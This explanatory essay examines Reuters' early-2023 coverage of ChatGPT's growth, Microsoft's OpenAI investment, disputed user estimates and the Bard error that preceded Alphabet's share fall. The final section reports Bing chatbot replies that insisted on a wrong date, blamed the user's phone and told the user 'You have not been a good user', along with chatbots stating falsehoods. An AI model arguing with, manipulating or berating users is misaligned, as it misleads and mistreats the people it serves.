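# How Reuters reported the ChatGPT boom and the Microsoft-OpenAI deal, January to March 2023

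## Reuters, ChatGPT and OpenAI at the end of 2022

Reuters is an international news agency that sells its reports to other news outlets, which reprint them, and to financial firms, which act on them. In the first three months of 2023, its reporters followed the rapid growth of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the San Francisco company OpenAI, and Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in that company. They also covered the competition between Microsoft's search engine Bing and Google's chatbot Bard, and the March release of GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model. Several of the numbers in those stories came from people Reuters did not name. Much relevant evidence about those numbers has since become public, including internal emails and testimony from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and Microsoft.

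The coverage builds on a Reuters story of 15 December 2022 about OpenAI's expected revenue. Its reliability depends partly on how a news agency puts a story together.

### How a news agency works

Reuters publishes a big story in stages, starting with an alert, a single line in capitals that gives the essential fact. According to Refinitiv's *Real-Time News* (2020), a guide for financial clients who receive Reuters reports as data, two to four paragraphs of text follow 5 to 20 minutes later, and a fuller version marked "UPDATE 1" comes 20 to 30 minutes after that. Each further update replaces the one before it, sometimes under a new headline. Reuters told reporters in its handbook, in an edition archived in 2011, to carry the facts of the old version into the new one because the old one would disappear from clients' screens.

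Hundreds of outlets reprint Reuters reports, and two outlets can run the same story with different headlines and paragraphs because they picked it up at different hours. Under guidelines archived in March 2023, Reuters required a client that reproduced a substantial part of a report to credit the agency prominently. A client that only took facts or quotes for its own article had to give "reasonable attribution". The credit line is worth checking because ten articles that all credit Reuters for a story amount to one piece of reporting.

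Financial clients use the news to trade. According to LSEG's *Exclusive news from Reuters*, the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) is the only supplier of Reuters news to finance professionals. LSEG advertises that its customers get the agency's exclusives first. Some of them feed the reports straight into trading programs. Others read and trade at once, according to IBT's *Briefing Notes* on the agency, so a mistake in an alert can cost money before the rest of the story is written.

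An exclusive is a story that an outlet says it is the first to report, often from sources it does not name. Reuters' handbook ranked unnamed sources as the weakest kind. They had to have direct knowledge of the matter or speak for someone who did, and a reporter normally needed two or three of them. A story that rested on one needed a supervisor's approval, and nobody was to refer to a single source as "sources". In the agency's later rules, *Standards & Values*, the editors accept sole responsibility for the accuracy of what unnamed sources tell them.

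In a "pickup", Reuters passes on a story that a rival has broken. The reporter must name the rival, try to confirm the story and tell readers if the attempt failed. An unconfirmed pickup is evidence only that the rival published the story. One article can combine a pickup with Reuters's own reporting. The December story, for example, said that Microsoft had looked at adding to its stake in OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal had reported this first, and two people had since told Reuters the same.

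### ChatGPT and the company behind it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) announced it as a free "research preview" meant to collect users' feedback. The chatbot used a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text, which enables it to answer prompts. The model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

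To train the model to hold a conversation, OpenAI first had people write sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model on them. People then ranked different answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score answers, and adjusted the chatbot to favour answers that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It rewards answers that people prefer, and OpenAI warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect ones, in part because this stage of training had no "source of truth" to check them against. The chatbot could also refuse to answer a question, then answer it correctly when the wording changed slightly.

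On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "very much a research release", VentureBeat reported. Two members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the release from screenshots on social media, according to their testimony in the Musk lawsuit. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, drew on that testimony in January 2026 after going through more than 200 documents. Musk's lawyers chose many of those documents to support his case, so they are a partial record, though the emails and messages in them date from the time of the events.

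OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. The non-profit kept control. Reuters later reported the limit as 100 times the sum invested, or less for future backers. In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling OpenAI computing power.

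Microsoft invested $1 billion that month, with an option on a second billion, and received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. Although it had no seat on the board, Microsoft could also block major decisions, including any change to the company's structure, because these needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. This power drew less notice than the other terms. The capped-profit arrangement lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company with Microsoft's consent and the non-profit became a minority shareholder.

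In March 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI closed another deal, for up to $2 billion. GeekWire noted that neither company disclosed it until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a far larger investment. The public figure for Microsoft's commitment was therefore too low in December 2022, when Reuters described OpenAI as backed by $1 billion from Microsoft.

They also could not have known how hard OpenAI was already pursuing revenue. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that $100 million in revenue was the goal people at the company cited most in 2022. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see that figure before investing up to $10 billion more.

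### The exclusive of 15 December 2022

Fifteen days after ChatGPT's release, *Exclusive-ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion "by 2024", which most likely meant the calendar year 2024. The article cited three people "briefed on OpenAI's recent pitch to investors", who may have heard the pitch themselves or been told about it by someone who had. The forecast was therefore part of OpenAI's effort to raise money, and Reuters got it secondhand. OpenAI's spokesperson declined to comment.

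Only one of the three sources gave the other large figure, a valuation of $20 billion, and the reporters said so. The valuation came from a secondary share sale, in which existing shareholders sell to new buyers. Such a sale shows what somebody would pay for part of the company, but the company receives no money from it.

Some large venture-capital firms turned OpenAI down in 2022 because they doubted that it could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google, according to people who knew about the fundraising and had not invested themselves. People who have declined a deal have a reason to describe it as a poor one. Dastin and colleagues added that the profit cap was an unusual restriction for venture capitalists, who accept many failures in return for a few enormous successes. Hood's email suggests that a cap of this size would rarely have reduced anyone's returns, though an investor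 might still have disliked it on principle.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was the only senior figure who spoke on the record. Reuters asked him whether Microsoft saw such technology as experimental or strategic. Smith replied that 2023 would bring advances "that people two years ago would have expected in 2033", and that they would be extremely important to Microsoft's future. His comparison is close to untestable, since nobody had written down what people in 2020 expected of 2033. Smith was speaking for a company that supplied OpenAI's computing power and, as the court documents have since shown, had been negotiating a new investment since the summer.

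Much of the article was about where revenue might come from. OpenAI charged developers small fees to use its models, such as about two cents for an image. At that price, OpenAI would have to sell ten billion images to bring in $200 million. Jasper, a start-up that used OpenAI's technology in its tool for writing advertisements, had 80,000 marketers as users and expected about $80 million in revenue for 2022, according to one unnamed person. The used-car retailer CarMax had bought OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud to summarise customer reviews. Victor Riparbelli, who ran the video start-up Synthesia, said the money so far was "in a lot of the more boring use cases".

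ChatGPT itself was hardly seen as a business. Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher who ran the start-up Hume AI, thought OpenAI had released it as a demonstration and a free way to gather feedback, and had begun to consider charging only because so many people used it. Altman had called the cost of running it "eye-watering".

PYMNTS's *AI Chatbot Maker OpenAI Expects $1B in Revenue by 2024* soon repeated the forecast, crediting Reuters and its three sources, and added no source of its own for the number.

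### How the forecast turned out

OpenAI beat both figures easily. *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023), a Fortune summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, gives OpenAI's 2022 revenue as just $28 million, against a loss of about $540 million. If that is right, OpenAI fell well short of its $100 million goal, unless the goal referred to annualised monthly revenue. It also earned roughly a third of what Jasper expected to make with OpenAI's technology. The forecast for 2023 implied sevenfold growth. By August of that year OpenAI was taking in about $80 million a month, enough to reach the full-year forecast in ten or eleven weeks.

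ChatGPT alone brought in $700 million in 2023, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2024), three and a half times what OpenAI had projected for its entire business. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), gave a figure of $2 billion for 2023, but this was annualised revenue, the pace of sales at one moment projected over a full year. In a company that grows this fast, annualised revenue is far higher than actual revenue. Friar's figure for 2025 was more than $20 billion, while the company's accounts for that year show about $13 billion. GeekWire mistakenly reprinted Friar's figures as plain revenue.

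The evidence for 2024 is better. Reuters had reported a projection of $1 billion in revenue for that year. In September 2024, OpenAI expected $3.7 billion, according to documents seen by The New York Times and described in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024). *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports that audited accounts leaked in June 2026 support that figure, and that the Financial Times had verified the accounts.

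The forecast in OpenAI's pitch to investors was far too low, probably because it left out ChatGPT. Reuters said only that the pitch was recent, but the chatbot was two weeks old and free when the story ran. Of the $3.7 billion that OpenAI later expected for 2024, $2.7 billion was to come from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses that used its technology. The $1 billion equals the old forecast. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if OpenAI had been about right about its sales to developers and companies and had not counted on millions of people paying for a chatbot.

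Reuters reported what OpenAI was telling investors, so a missed forecast would not make its report wrong. The closest thing to outside support is a remark in The Information's 2023 findings that revenue had exceeded the figures OpenAI earlier gave its shareholders.

The article opened with the question of how OpenAI would make money, but the forecast covered only revenue. Costs also grew. OpenAI lost $5.09 billion in 2024, according to leaked accounts, and in 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the weeks after the Reuters story, the narrower question was whether OpenAI would charge for ChatGPT and who would pay for the computing in the meantime.

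It was also unclear at the end of 2022 whether OpenAI would threaten Google. Dastin and colleagues called OpenAI a potential competitor to Google's search engine because ChatGPT had a million users, but they gave no evidence that people had begun to search less. They also reported that Google had built similarly powerful technology but had not released it, partly out of concern that flawed answers could harm users and its reputation. The venture capitalists in the same article had declined to invest in OpenAI because they thought it might not be able to compete with Google. Google declined to comment.

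## Microsoft's investment and the estimate of 100 million users

By January 2023 Microsoft was the company most likely to pay for ChatGPT's computing. Semafor reported on 9 January, in *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023), that Microsoft had been in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. Venture-capital firms would also invest, and the deal would value OpenAI at $29 billion, including the new money. Semafor cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter" and described documents sent to prospective investors that set a target of closing the deal by the end of 2022.

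The next day, Reuters' *Microsoft in talks to invest US$10 billion in ChatGPT-owner OpenAI* (2023) repeated Semafor's report and named Semafor in the headline. Microsoft declined to comment, OpenAI had not replied, and Reuters did not confirm the talks through a source of its own. Semafor had warned that the amount and terms could change and the deal could still fall through. Those warnings are missing from the copy on the Jamaican site Our Today, though the site may have cut them.

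The same copy contains a small error. It repeats the December forecast of $200 million in revenue "next year", which meant 2023 when Reuters first wrote it but means 2024 in a story published in January 2023. Someone probably carried the phrase over from the older text.

A week later Reuters reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where executives were talking about ChatGPT. The version in Hit 96.7's *Davos 2023* (2023) repeats what Reuters had reported in December, that Microsoft had a $1 billion investment "that it has looked at increasing", and does not mention $10 billion. Microsoft said that week that it would sell ChatGPT to its cloud customers. Matthew Prince, who ran the internet company Cloudflare, told Reuters that the technology was good enough to work as a junior programmer. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armies, called it "obviously useful for war".

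Microsoft announced the investment on 23 January and described it only as "multibillion dollar". In the Reuters story that the Cyprus Mail carried, a Microsoft spokesperson would not discuss the terms, and the reporter attributed the $10 billion figure to "some media outlets". OpenAI's own announcement (2023) was equally vague, but it mentioned that Microsoft had invested in 2021 as well as in 2019. The Reuters story compared the new investment only with the $1 billion invested in 2019.

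Semafor's figure of $10 billion was right. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, one of Microsoft's lawyers listed the "$10 billion investment" of 2023 among the milestones of the partnership, GeekWire reported. Adding that amount to the $1 billion invested in 2019 and the up to $2 billion in 2021 also gives the $13 billion that Microsoft reported to its board as its cumulative investment.

Reuters wrote in early February that Microsoft was providing the $10 billion as a mixture of cash and cloud computing, without saying how much of each. Semafor expected OpenAI to spend most of the money on Microsoft's cloud, so much of it would return to Microsoft as revenue. Semafor's reporter therefore thought the investment "isn't much of a gamble".

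### What Microsoft stood to gain

Under the terms Semafor reported, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. After that it would hold a 49% stake, other investors would hold another 49%, and the non-profit would keep 2%. The profit cap would differ for each group of investors. Semafor could not establish whether OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud would count towards paying the investment back.

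The 49% stake is larger than the new money alone would normally buy. At a valuation of $29 billion, $10 billion is 34% of the company, and even all $13 billion would be only 45%. Microsoft's earlier investments, made when OpenAI was worth less, could explain the difference, but the reported terms do not confirm this.

In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI, about seven times the money. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target. A footnote in the memo added 20% a year from 2025, so four annual increases would take it to 92 × 1.2⁴, or about $191 billion. Musk's lawyer questioned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the memo in court on 11 May 2026.

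The $92 billion was probably the cap on Microsoft's return, or a number derived from it, because an ordinary profit forecast would not rise by a fixed 20% every year. If so, the cap was far tighter than the 100-fold return that OpenAI allowed its first investors in 2019, though it would double within four years.

OpenAI had just lost about $540 million in a year, and it would have needed nearly $180 billion in profit to pay out that much. This estimate assumes that Semafor's percentages applied to the whole $13 billion and that the $92 billion included the original stake. Microsoft, taking 75% of profits, would recover its $13 billion once OpenAI had earned about $17 billion. OpenAI would then have to earn another $161 billion for Microsoft's 49% share to reach the remaining $79 billion.

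Nadella confirmed the memo's figures and testified that the return could as easily have been zero. He also said that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, which the $13 billion does not include, because it could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. He called the decision a "one-way door". In an April 2022 email, written while Microsoft was preparing to invest, he had worried that OpenAI might become the next Microsoft and Microsoft the next IBM. IBM had given Microsoft its start in personal computers and then lost the market to it.

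Microsoft and OpenAI changed the 2023 terms in a restructuring in October 2025, which removed the caps on Microsoft's return and gave it 27% of OpenAI. At the $500 billion valuation used at the time, that stake was worth $135 billion, more than ten times what Microsoft had put in. GeekWire found in the court filings that both companies' bankers had given OpenAI lower values during the negotiations. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued it at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. At Morgan Stanley's valuation, a 27% stake would be worth between $33 billion and $48 billion.

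OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. In 2026 the two companies revised the deal again, making Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and letting OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to $38 billion according to The Information.

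The revenue so far bears out Amy Hood's expectation that the cloud business would matter most to Microsoft. Citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of its total. That is as much as Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI in January 2023, though it is revenue before the high cost of the data centres is deducted.

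### The UBS estimate

Nine days after Microsoft's announcement, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS sent out a research note on ChatGPT's growth. In *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Hu (2023) reported for Reuters that the chatbot had reached an estimated 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after its release. Hu added that about 13 million unique visitors had used it each day that month, more than double the December level. TikTok had needed about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years.

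A service's monthly active users are the people who use it at least once in a month. Only OpenAI could count them directly, and UBS did not have its records. The bank used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates a website's unique visitors, meaning the different people or devices that open the site, whether or not they go on to use it. Hu made clear that the 100 million was an estimate and that the daily figure came from Similarweb, but she did not explain the difference between a visitor and a user.

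The trade publication AI Business, which had seen the UBS note, gave a more precise figure of 123 million. Its article, part of which survives as Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says*, describes this figure as "monthly active users" in one paragraph and "monthly unique visitors" in another. The analysts put the growth at 116% in a month and compared the total with the number of people who visited Microsoft's search engine Bing in December.

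ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a short commentary from a Washington think tank, gives the missing December number, a UBS figure of 57 million users that it credits to Hu's story. Growth of 116% on 57 million gives 123 million. It is therefore very likely that 100 million was a milestone the visitor estimate had passed, and that the "users" were visitors. Fortune (2023) also wrote of "more than" 100 million.

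The two numbers in Hu's story also imply how often people visited. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes 403 million daily visits, an average of about four days in the month for each of 100 million people. With 123 million people, the average is 3.3 days.

Even that may be too high, because the 13 million was probably a late-January level. AI Business gave it as the average "as of Jan. 28". Carr reported in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, on Similarweb's site, that traffic had grown by an average of 3.4% a day over the past month and peaked on 31 January with 28 million visits from 15.7 million unique visitors. If visitors grew at the same pace as traffic, there were about 5.6 million a day at the start of the month and about 10 million on average. The 123 million would then have come on two or three days each, on average. Many of them may have used the chatbot only once,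 or tried to use it without success.

### OpenAI's own numbers

Two days after the UBS note, the New York Times published much lower figures. Two people with knowledge of the numbers said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison (2023), a software developer, found the Times's user figure much more reliable than the estimate of 100 million. He pointed out that Similarweb estimated traffic partly from what browser extensions recorded.

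A private message made public in 2026 supports the lower figures. In mid-January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month, and said the only real reason to hurry was that "we are just so out of capacity". Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers had signed up. Altman replied that legal issues had delayed the launch. He said OpenAI had 6 million daily active users, as many as it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The $20 monthly subscription went on sale on 1 February.

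Altman was writing to his largest investor and had no obvious reason to understate the number. His figure of 6 million is close to the Times's five million visits a day and less than half of Similarweb's 13 million visitors. Altman and the Times's sources may have been using the same internal data, so the two figures do not fully confirm each other. But both came from inside the company or close to it, while UBS was estimating from outside.

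The people OpenAI turned away could account for part of the gap. Carr mentioned notices on the site saying ChatGPT was overloaded. Similarweb would count someone who opened the page and saw such a notice as a visitor, but OpenAI would not count them as an active user. On a day with 13 million visitors and 6 million users, up to 7 million people would have left without using the chatbot. Adding Altman's 50 million to the Times's 30 million gives 80 million, which is most of the UBS estimate.

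This explanation is an inference, and the addition is rough. Altman did not say what period his count covered, and anyone who failed to get in one day and succeeded the next belongs in both groups. Some visitors must also have looked at the page without trying to open an account, and a person with a phone and a laptop can count as two visitors. Similarweb's estimate may also have been too high.

The figures for visits fit the same explanation. Similarweb's figure of 25 million visits a day in late January is five times the five million reported by the Times, a wider gap than the one between visitors and users. People repeatedly reloading an overloaded page would widen the gap, as would a Times figure that was a few weeks old, because traffic was doubling about every three weeks.

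Altman's figure of 6 million users a day also allows a rough estimate of how many people used ChatGPT that month. If active users came back as often as the UBS figures imply visitors did, the monthly total would be between 46 million and 57 million. The ratio in the Times's figures gives about 36 million. Both estimates are well short of 100 million, though either would have been extraordinary for a two-month-old product.

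Later counts narrow the range only a little. Altman announced about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so ChatGPT must have passed 100 million monthly users by then, possibly well before. The New York Times later saw OpenAI documents showing around 100 million monthly users in March 2024, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). That is hard to reconcile with Altman's announcement unless use had fallen or the March figure was really weekly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* lists 110 million users for January 2024, based on reports in The Information, but doesn't specify whether they were weekly or monthly. If the March figure is correct, 100 million monthly users in January 2023 would mean that ChatGPT had no net growth in the following fourteen months, which is another reason to doubt the UBS estimate.

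OpenAI has since released more data, most of it about later years. The regional growth charts in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) begin in July 2023 and show change relative to that month, so they give no total for January 2023. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) follows the product from its launch and reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025.

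### The growth record

Hu's story called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history and attributed this to UBS. The sentence she quoted from the UBS note made a weaker claim: in 20 years of following the internet, the analysts wrote, "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* suggests that the claim of a record probably misreported this hedged remark. That may be unfair to Reuters, since Fortune also attributed the claim to the note.

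The research group AI Impacts disagreed that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing app. It compared the early growth of several popular apps and found that the 2016 mobile game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster. The game had months of publicity before its release, while ChatGPT had almost none. Epoch AI is less sure about the comparison, because Pokémon GO's 100 million were downloads, and a download is easier to get than a monthly user. But ChatGPT's 100 million were probably website visitors, and opening a web page is easier than downloading an app.

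The same problem affects the apps in Hu's story. Her figures for TikTok and Instagram came from another company, Sensor Tower, and covered services that most people had to install, while ChatGPT was still only a website. The comparison gives a fair idea of how unusual ChatGPT's growth was, but it cannot establish a record to the month.

In July 2023 Meta's social network Threads passed 100 million sign-ups in five days. Reuters reported, in a story carried by VOA (2023), that Threads had overtaken ChatGPT as the fastest-growing online platform to reach that mark. The number came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and counted accounts, which do not show how many people were still using Threads a month later. The version in the Daily Maverick repeats that ChatGPT "became the fastest-growing consumer application in history" in January, according to UBS, and does not mention the Times's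 lower figure.

OpenAI still describes itself as the fastest technology platform to reach 100 million users. GeekWire also stated as fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, in the January 2026 article that published Altman's message about 6 million daily users.

In June 2026, Reuters reported another record, again based on an outside estimate. ChatGPT's mobile app had passed 1 billion monthly users in May, faster than any app before it, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Varghese (2026) in *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. This time OpenAI soon published a comparable number, announcing more than 1 billion active users on 31 July, in a report carried by CTV News, some months later than it had reportedly planned. By the end of September, the company was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей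 ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

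## Bing, Bard and the fall in Alphabet's shares

Five days after the UBS note, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. On Monday 6 February, Dastin (2023) reported in *Google unveils ChatGPT rival Bard, AI search plans in battle with Microsoft* that Google would open Bard to test users and then to the public within weeks. Bard ran on a small version of Google's large language model, LaMDA, that needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people. It drew on current information from the web, whereas ChatGPT's knowledge ended in 2021. Google also promised AI summaries in its search engine for questions with no single answer, such as whether the guitar or the piano is easier to learn, but did not say when.

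Dastin mentioned a demonstration in which Bard "bulleted three answers to a query about a space telescope's discoveries". One of those answers contained the error that Reuters reported two days later. Dastin also gave UBS's December figure for ChatGPT as 57 million "unique visitors", which is further evidence that UBS's January figure of 100 million "users" also counted visitors.

Microsoft launched the new Bing on Tuesday. A chatbot beside the ordinary search results could summarise web pages, plan a trip or write an email, and gave links to its sources. Microsoft (2023) estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches "go unanswered", but did not explain how it got the figure. The chatbot combined fresh results from Bing with a new OpenAI model. The model was GPT-4, though officials would not tell Reuters whether it was. They acknowledged that the chatbot could still state falsehoods.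 Only a limited number of people could use it at first, and everyone else had to join a waiting list.

Dastin (2023) reported in *Microsoft packs Bing search engine, Edge browser with AI* that Microsoft expected every percentage point of the search market it gained to bring in another $2 billion in advertising. Google, with about 90% of the market, had just taken in $42.6 billion from search in one quarter. That works out to roughly $1.9 billion a year for each point, so Microsoft was assuming that any searches it won would earn as much as they had earned Google. Many investors thought both companies would benefit from the new technology. Microsoft's shares closed 4.2% higher that day, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 4.6%.

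### The telescope error

The most famous Reuters story of that month began as a few paragraphs about a mistake in an advertisement. *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (Coulter, 2023), published on Wednesday 8 February, described a short video that Google had posted on Twitter. The video showed Bard answering a question about which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries a parent could share with a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers credited the telescope with "the very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such pictures in 2004.

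Reuters later said it was the first to point out the error. It may have been the first news outlet to do so, though The Verge's *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) also credits New Scientist. Astronomers had noticed sooner, including Isabel Angelo, a doctoral student in astrophysics, who corrected Bard on Twitter on 7 February in a post that Digital Trends reproduced. Reuters also made a small mistake when it wrote that the error concerned "which satellite" had taken the first pictures. The Very Large Telescope, which took them, is on the ground.

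Bard's sentence was arguably close to right. NASA (2022) had announced the previous September that astronomers had used Webb "for the first time" to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system. Bard's sentence omitted the qualification that this was a first for Webb. *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question*, in the space-industry newsletter Payload, attributed the error to phrasing. It argued that Webb had taken the first images of one particular planet, HIP 65426 b, and so in a sense the first pictures of "a planet".

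This defence is factually wrong, because astronomers discovered HIP 65426 b in 2017 by photographing it with the Very Large Telescope. Bard's sentence would still be true if "the very first pictures" meant only the first taken by Webb, but few readers would take it that way, and a nine-year-old would be especially unlikely to. Google did not defend the sentence, and a spokesperson said the episode showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process".

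Another doubtful answer in Google's publicity got far less attention. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy* (2023), a paper on the new search chatbots, found that Bard, in a video demonstration, contradicted Google's own top search result about when the constellation Orion is visible.

### The $100 billion loss

Reuters rewrote the story several times during the day. Coulter's earliest version covered only the error, and the next added Google's launch event in Paris. A later version, preserved in the Irish Examiner as *Google parent shares fall as AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information*, reported that Alphabet's shares were down almost 8%, "outpacing declines in the broader index". By the evening, the story led with the share price and mentioned the telescope error much further down. This final version omitted the comparison with the broader index, so readers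 could not tell from it that other shares had fallen too.

That final version, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023), reported that Alphabet had lost $100 billion in market value (share price multiplied by number of shares). The shares had fallen as much as 9%, and trading volume was nearly three times its 50-day average. The opening sentence named two causes, the inaccurate answer and a company event that "failed to dazzle", but the headline mentioned only the first.

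The reported figure for Alphabet's loss in market value is right. Fortune (2023) put the company's market value at $1.27 trillion when the shares stood at about $99, which implies about 12.8 billion shares. The shares closed at $99.37, down 7.68%, according to MarketBeat, a stock-market news site. That fall of $8.27 a share reduced Alphabet's market value by about $106 billion. At the day's low, the loss would have been about $124 billion.

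More than half of Wednesday's loss reversed the previous day's gain. Tuesday's rise of 4.6% had added about $61 billion, so on Wednesday evening Alphabet was worth about $45 billion less than on Monday. The shares fell further, closing at $95.01 on Thursday and $94.57 on Friday. Friday's close was 12% below Tuesday's, a three-day loss of about $168 billion.

There seems to be no event study of the fall, which would compare the share price with the market and with the timing of each piece of news. The surviving time stamps are too rough for one. The Deccan Herald's *Google AI chatbot BARD offers inaccurate information in company ad* (2023) has a time stamp equivalent to 11:10 in London, more than three hours before the New York market opened. Another version of the same page gives a time five and a half hours later, which is the difference between Indian and London time, so one is probably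 a conversion error. The Verge had credited Reuters by 16:03 London time, an hour and a half into trading. Investors may therefore have read about the error before the market opened or only after the shares had started to fall.

Other evidence suggests that the error was not the main cause. The video had been public since Monday, and Alphabet's shares rose on Tuesday, though few people had noticed the mistake by then. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) does not mention the telescope. It reported that the shares slid during the Paris event, and quoted analysts at the investment bank Evercore who found "little incremental news" in it. Google had not explained how or when it would add Bard to its search engine. At one point a presenter could not find the phone needed for a demonstration.

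The analysts Reuters quoted disagreed about why the shares fell. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush called the sell-off "ChatGPT driven" in Reuters' earlier version of the story that day, but the final version omits his quote. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson blamed Google for falling behind in search and then rushing, which he saw as the cause of the wrong answer. In Al Jazeera's *Google shares tank 8% as AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023), the trader Dennis Dick gave the error more weight, calling it a "hiccup" for which investors were "severely punishing the stock".

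The error probably deepened a fall in Alphabet's shares that would have happened anyway. Investors already feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and could easily take a mistake in its own advertisement as proof. A broader worry also explains the further fall on Thursday better than one wrong sentence about a telescope does.

The simpler explanation spread anyway. Olson (2023) attributed the whole loss to the error in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, written for the US broadcaster NPR. Olson also wrote that the shares had balanced out by the close, but they closed down almost 8%. Olson had probably misread the line in the Reuters story that said the shares were roughly flat after hours. Nine days later Reuters itself wrote that Alphabet had lost $100 billion "on the day when it released a promotional video for Bard". Google had released the video two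 days before the fall, and Reuters no longer mentioned the Paris event.

Microsoft's presentation had contained worse errors. On 13 February the developer Dmitri Brereton showed that Bing had misstated figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's financial results, including an operating margin of 5.9% that was not in the document. Bing had also criticised a vacuum cleaner for being noisy and cited sources that did not mention noise, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). Nobody publicised these mistakes until six days after the presentation. MarketBeat had even used the Gap summary as an example of how much better Microsoft's event was than Google's.

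### Bing's erratic replies

As more people got access to Bing in the second week of February, they began to post strange conversations. When one user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and the film was not out yet. It suggested that the user's phone had a virus and added, "You have not been a good user". In another reply, it repeated "I am. I am not." over and over. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) describes an exchange, published by the Washington Post, in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after learning that it was talking to a journalist.

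Microsoft said that very long chats could "confuse the underlying chat model". A language model does not remember a conversation in the way a person does. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model one long text made up of Microsoft's instructions, any web pages that Bing has found, and everything the two sides have written so far. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given all of that text:

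P(next word | instructions, search results, all earlier messages)

The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. At the start of a chat, most of the text is Microsoft's instructions and the search results. After thirty exchanges, most of it is the conversation, including the model's earlier replies. If those were hostile, another hostile reply is a likely continuation, and it is then added to the text used for the next one. The argument about *Avatar* probably worked this way, with a reply defending the wrong date fitting the earlier conversation better than one correcting it.

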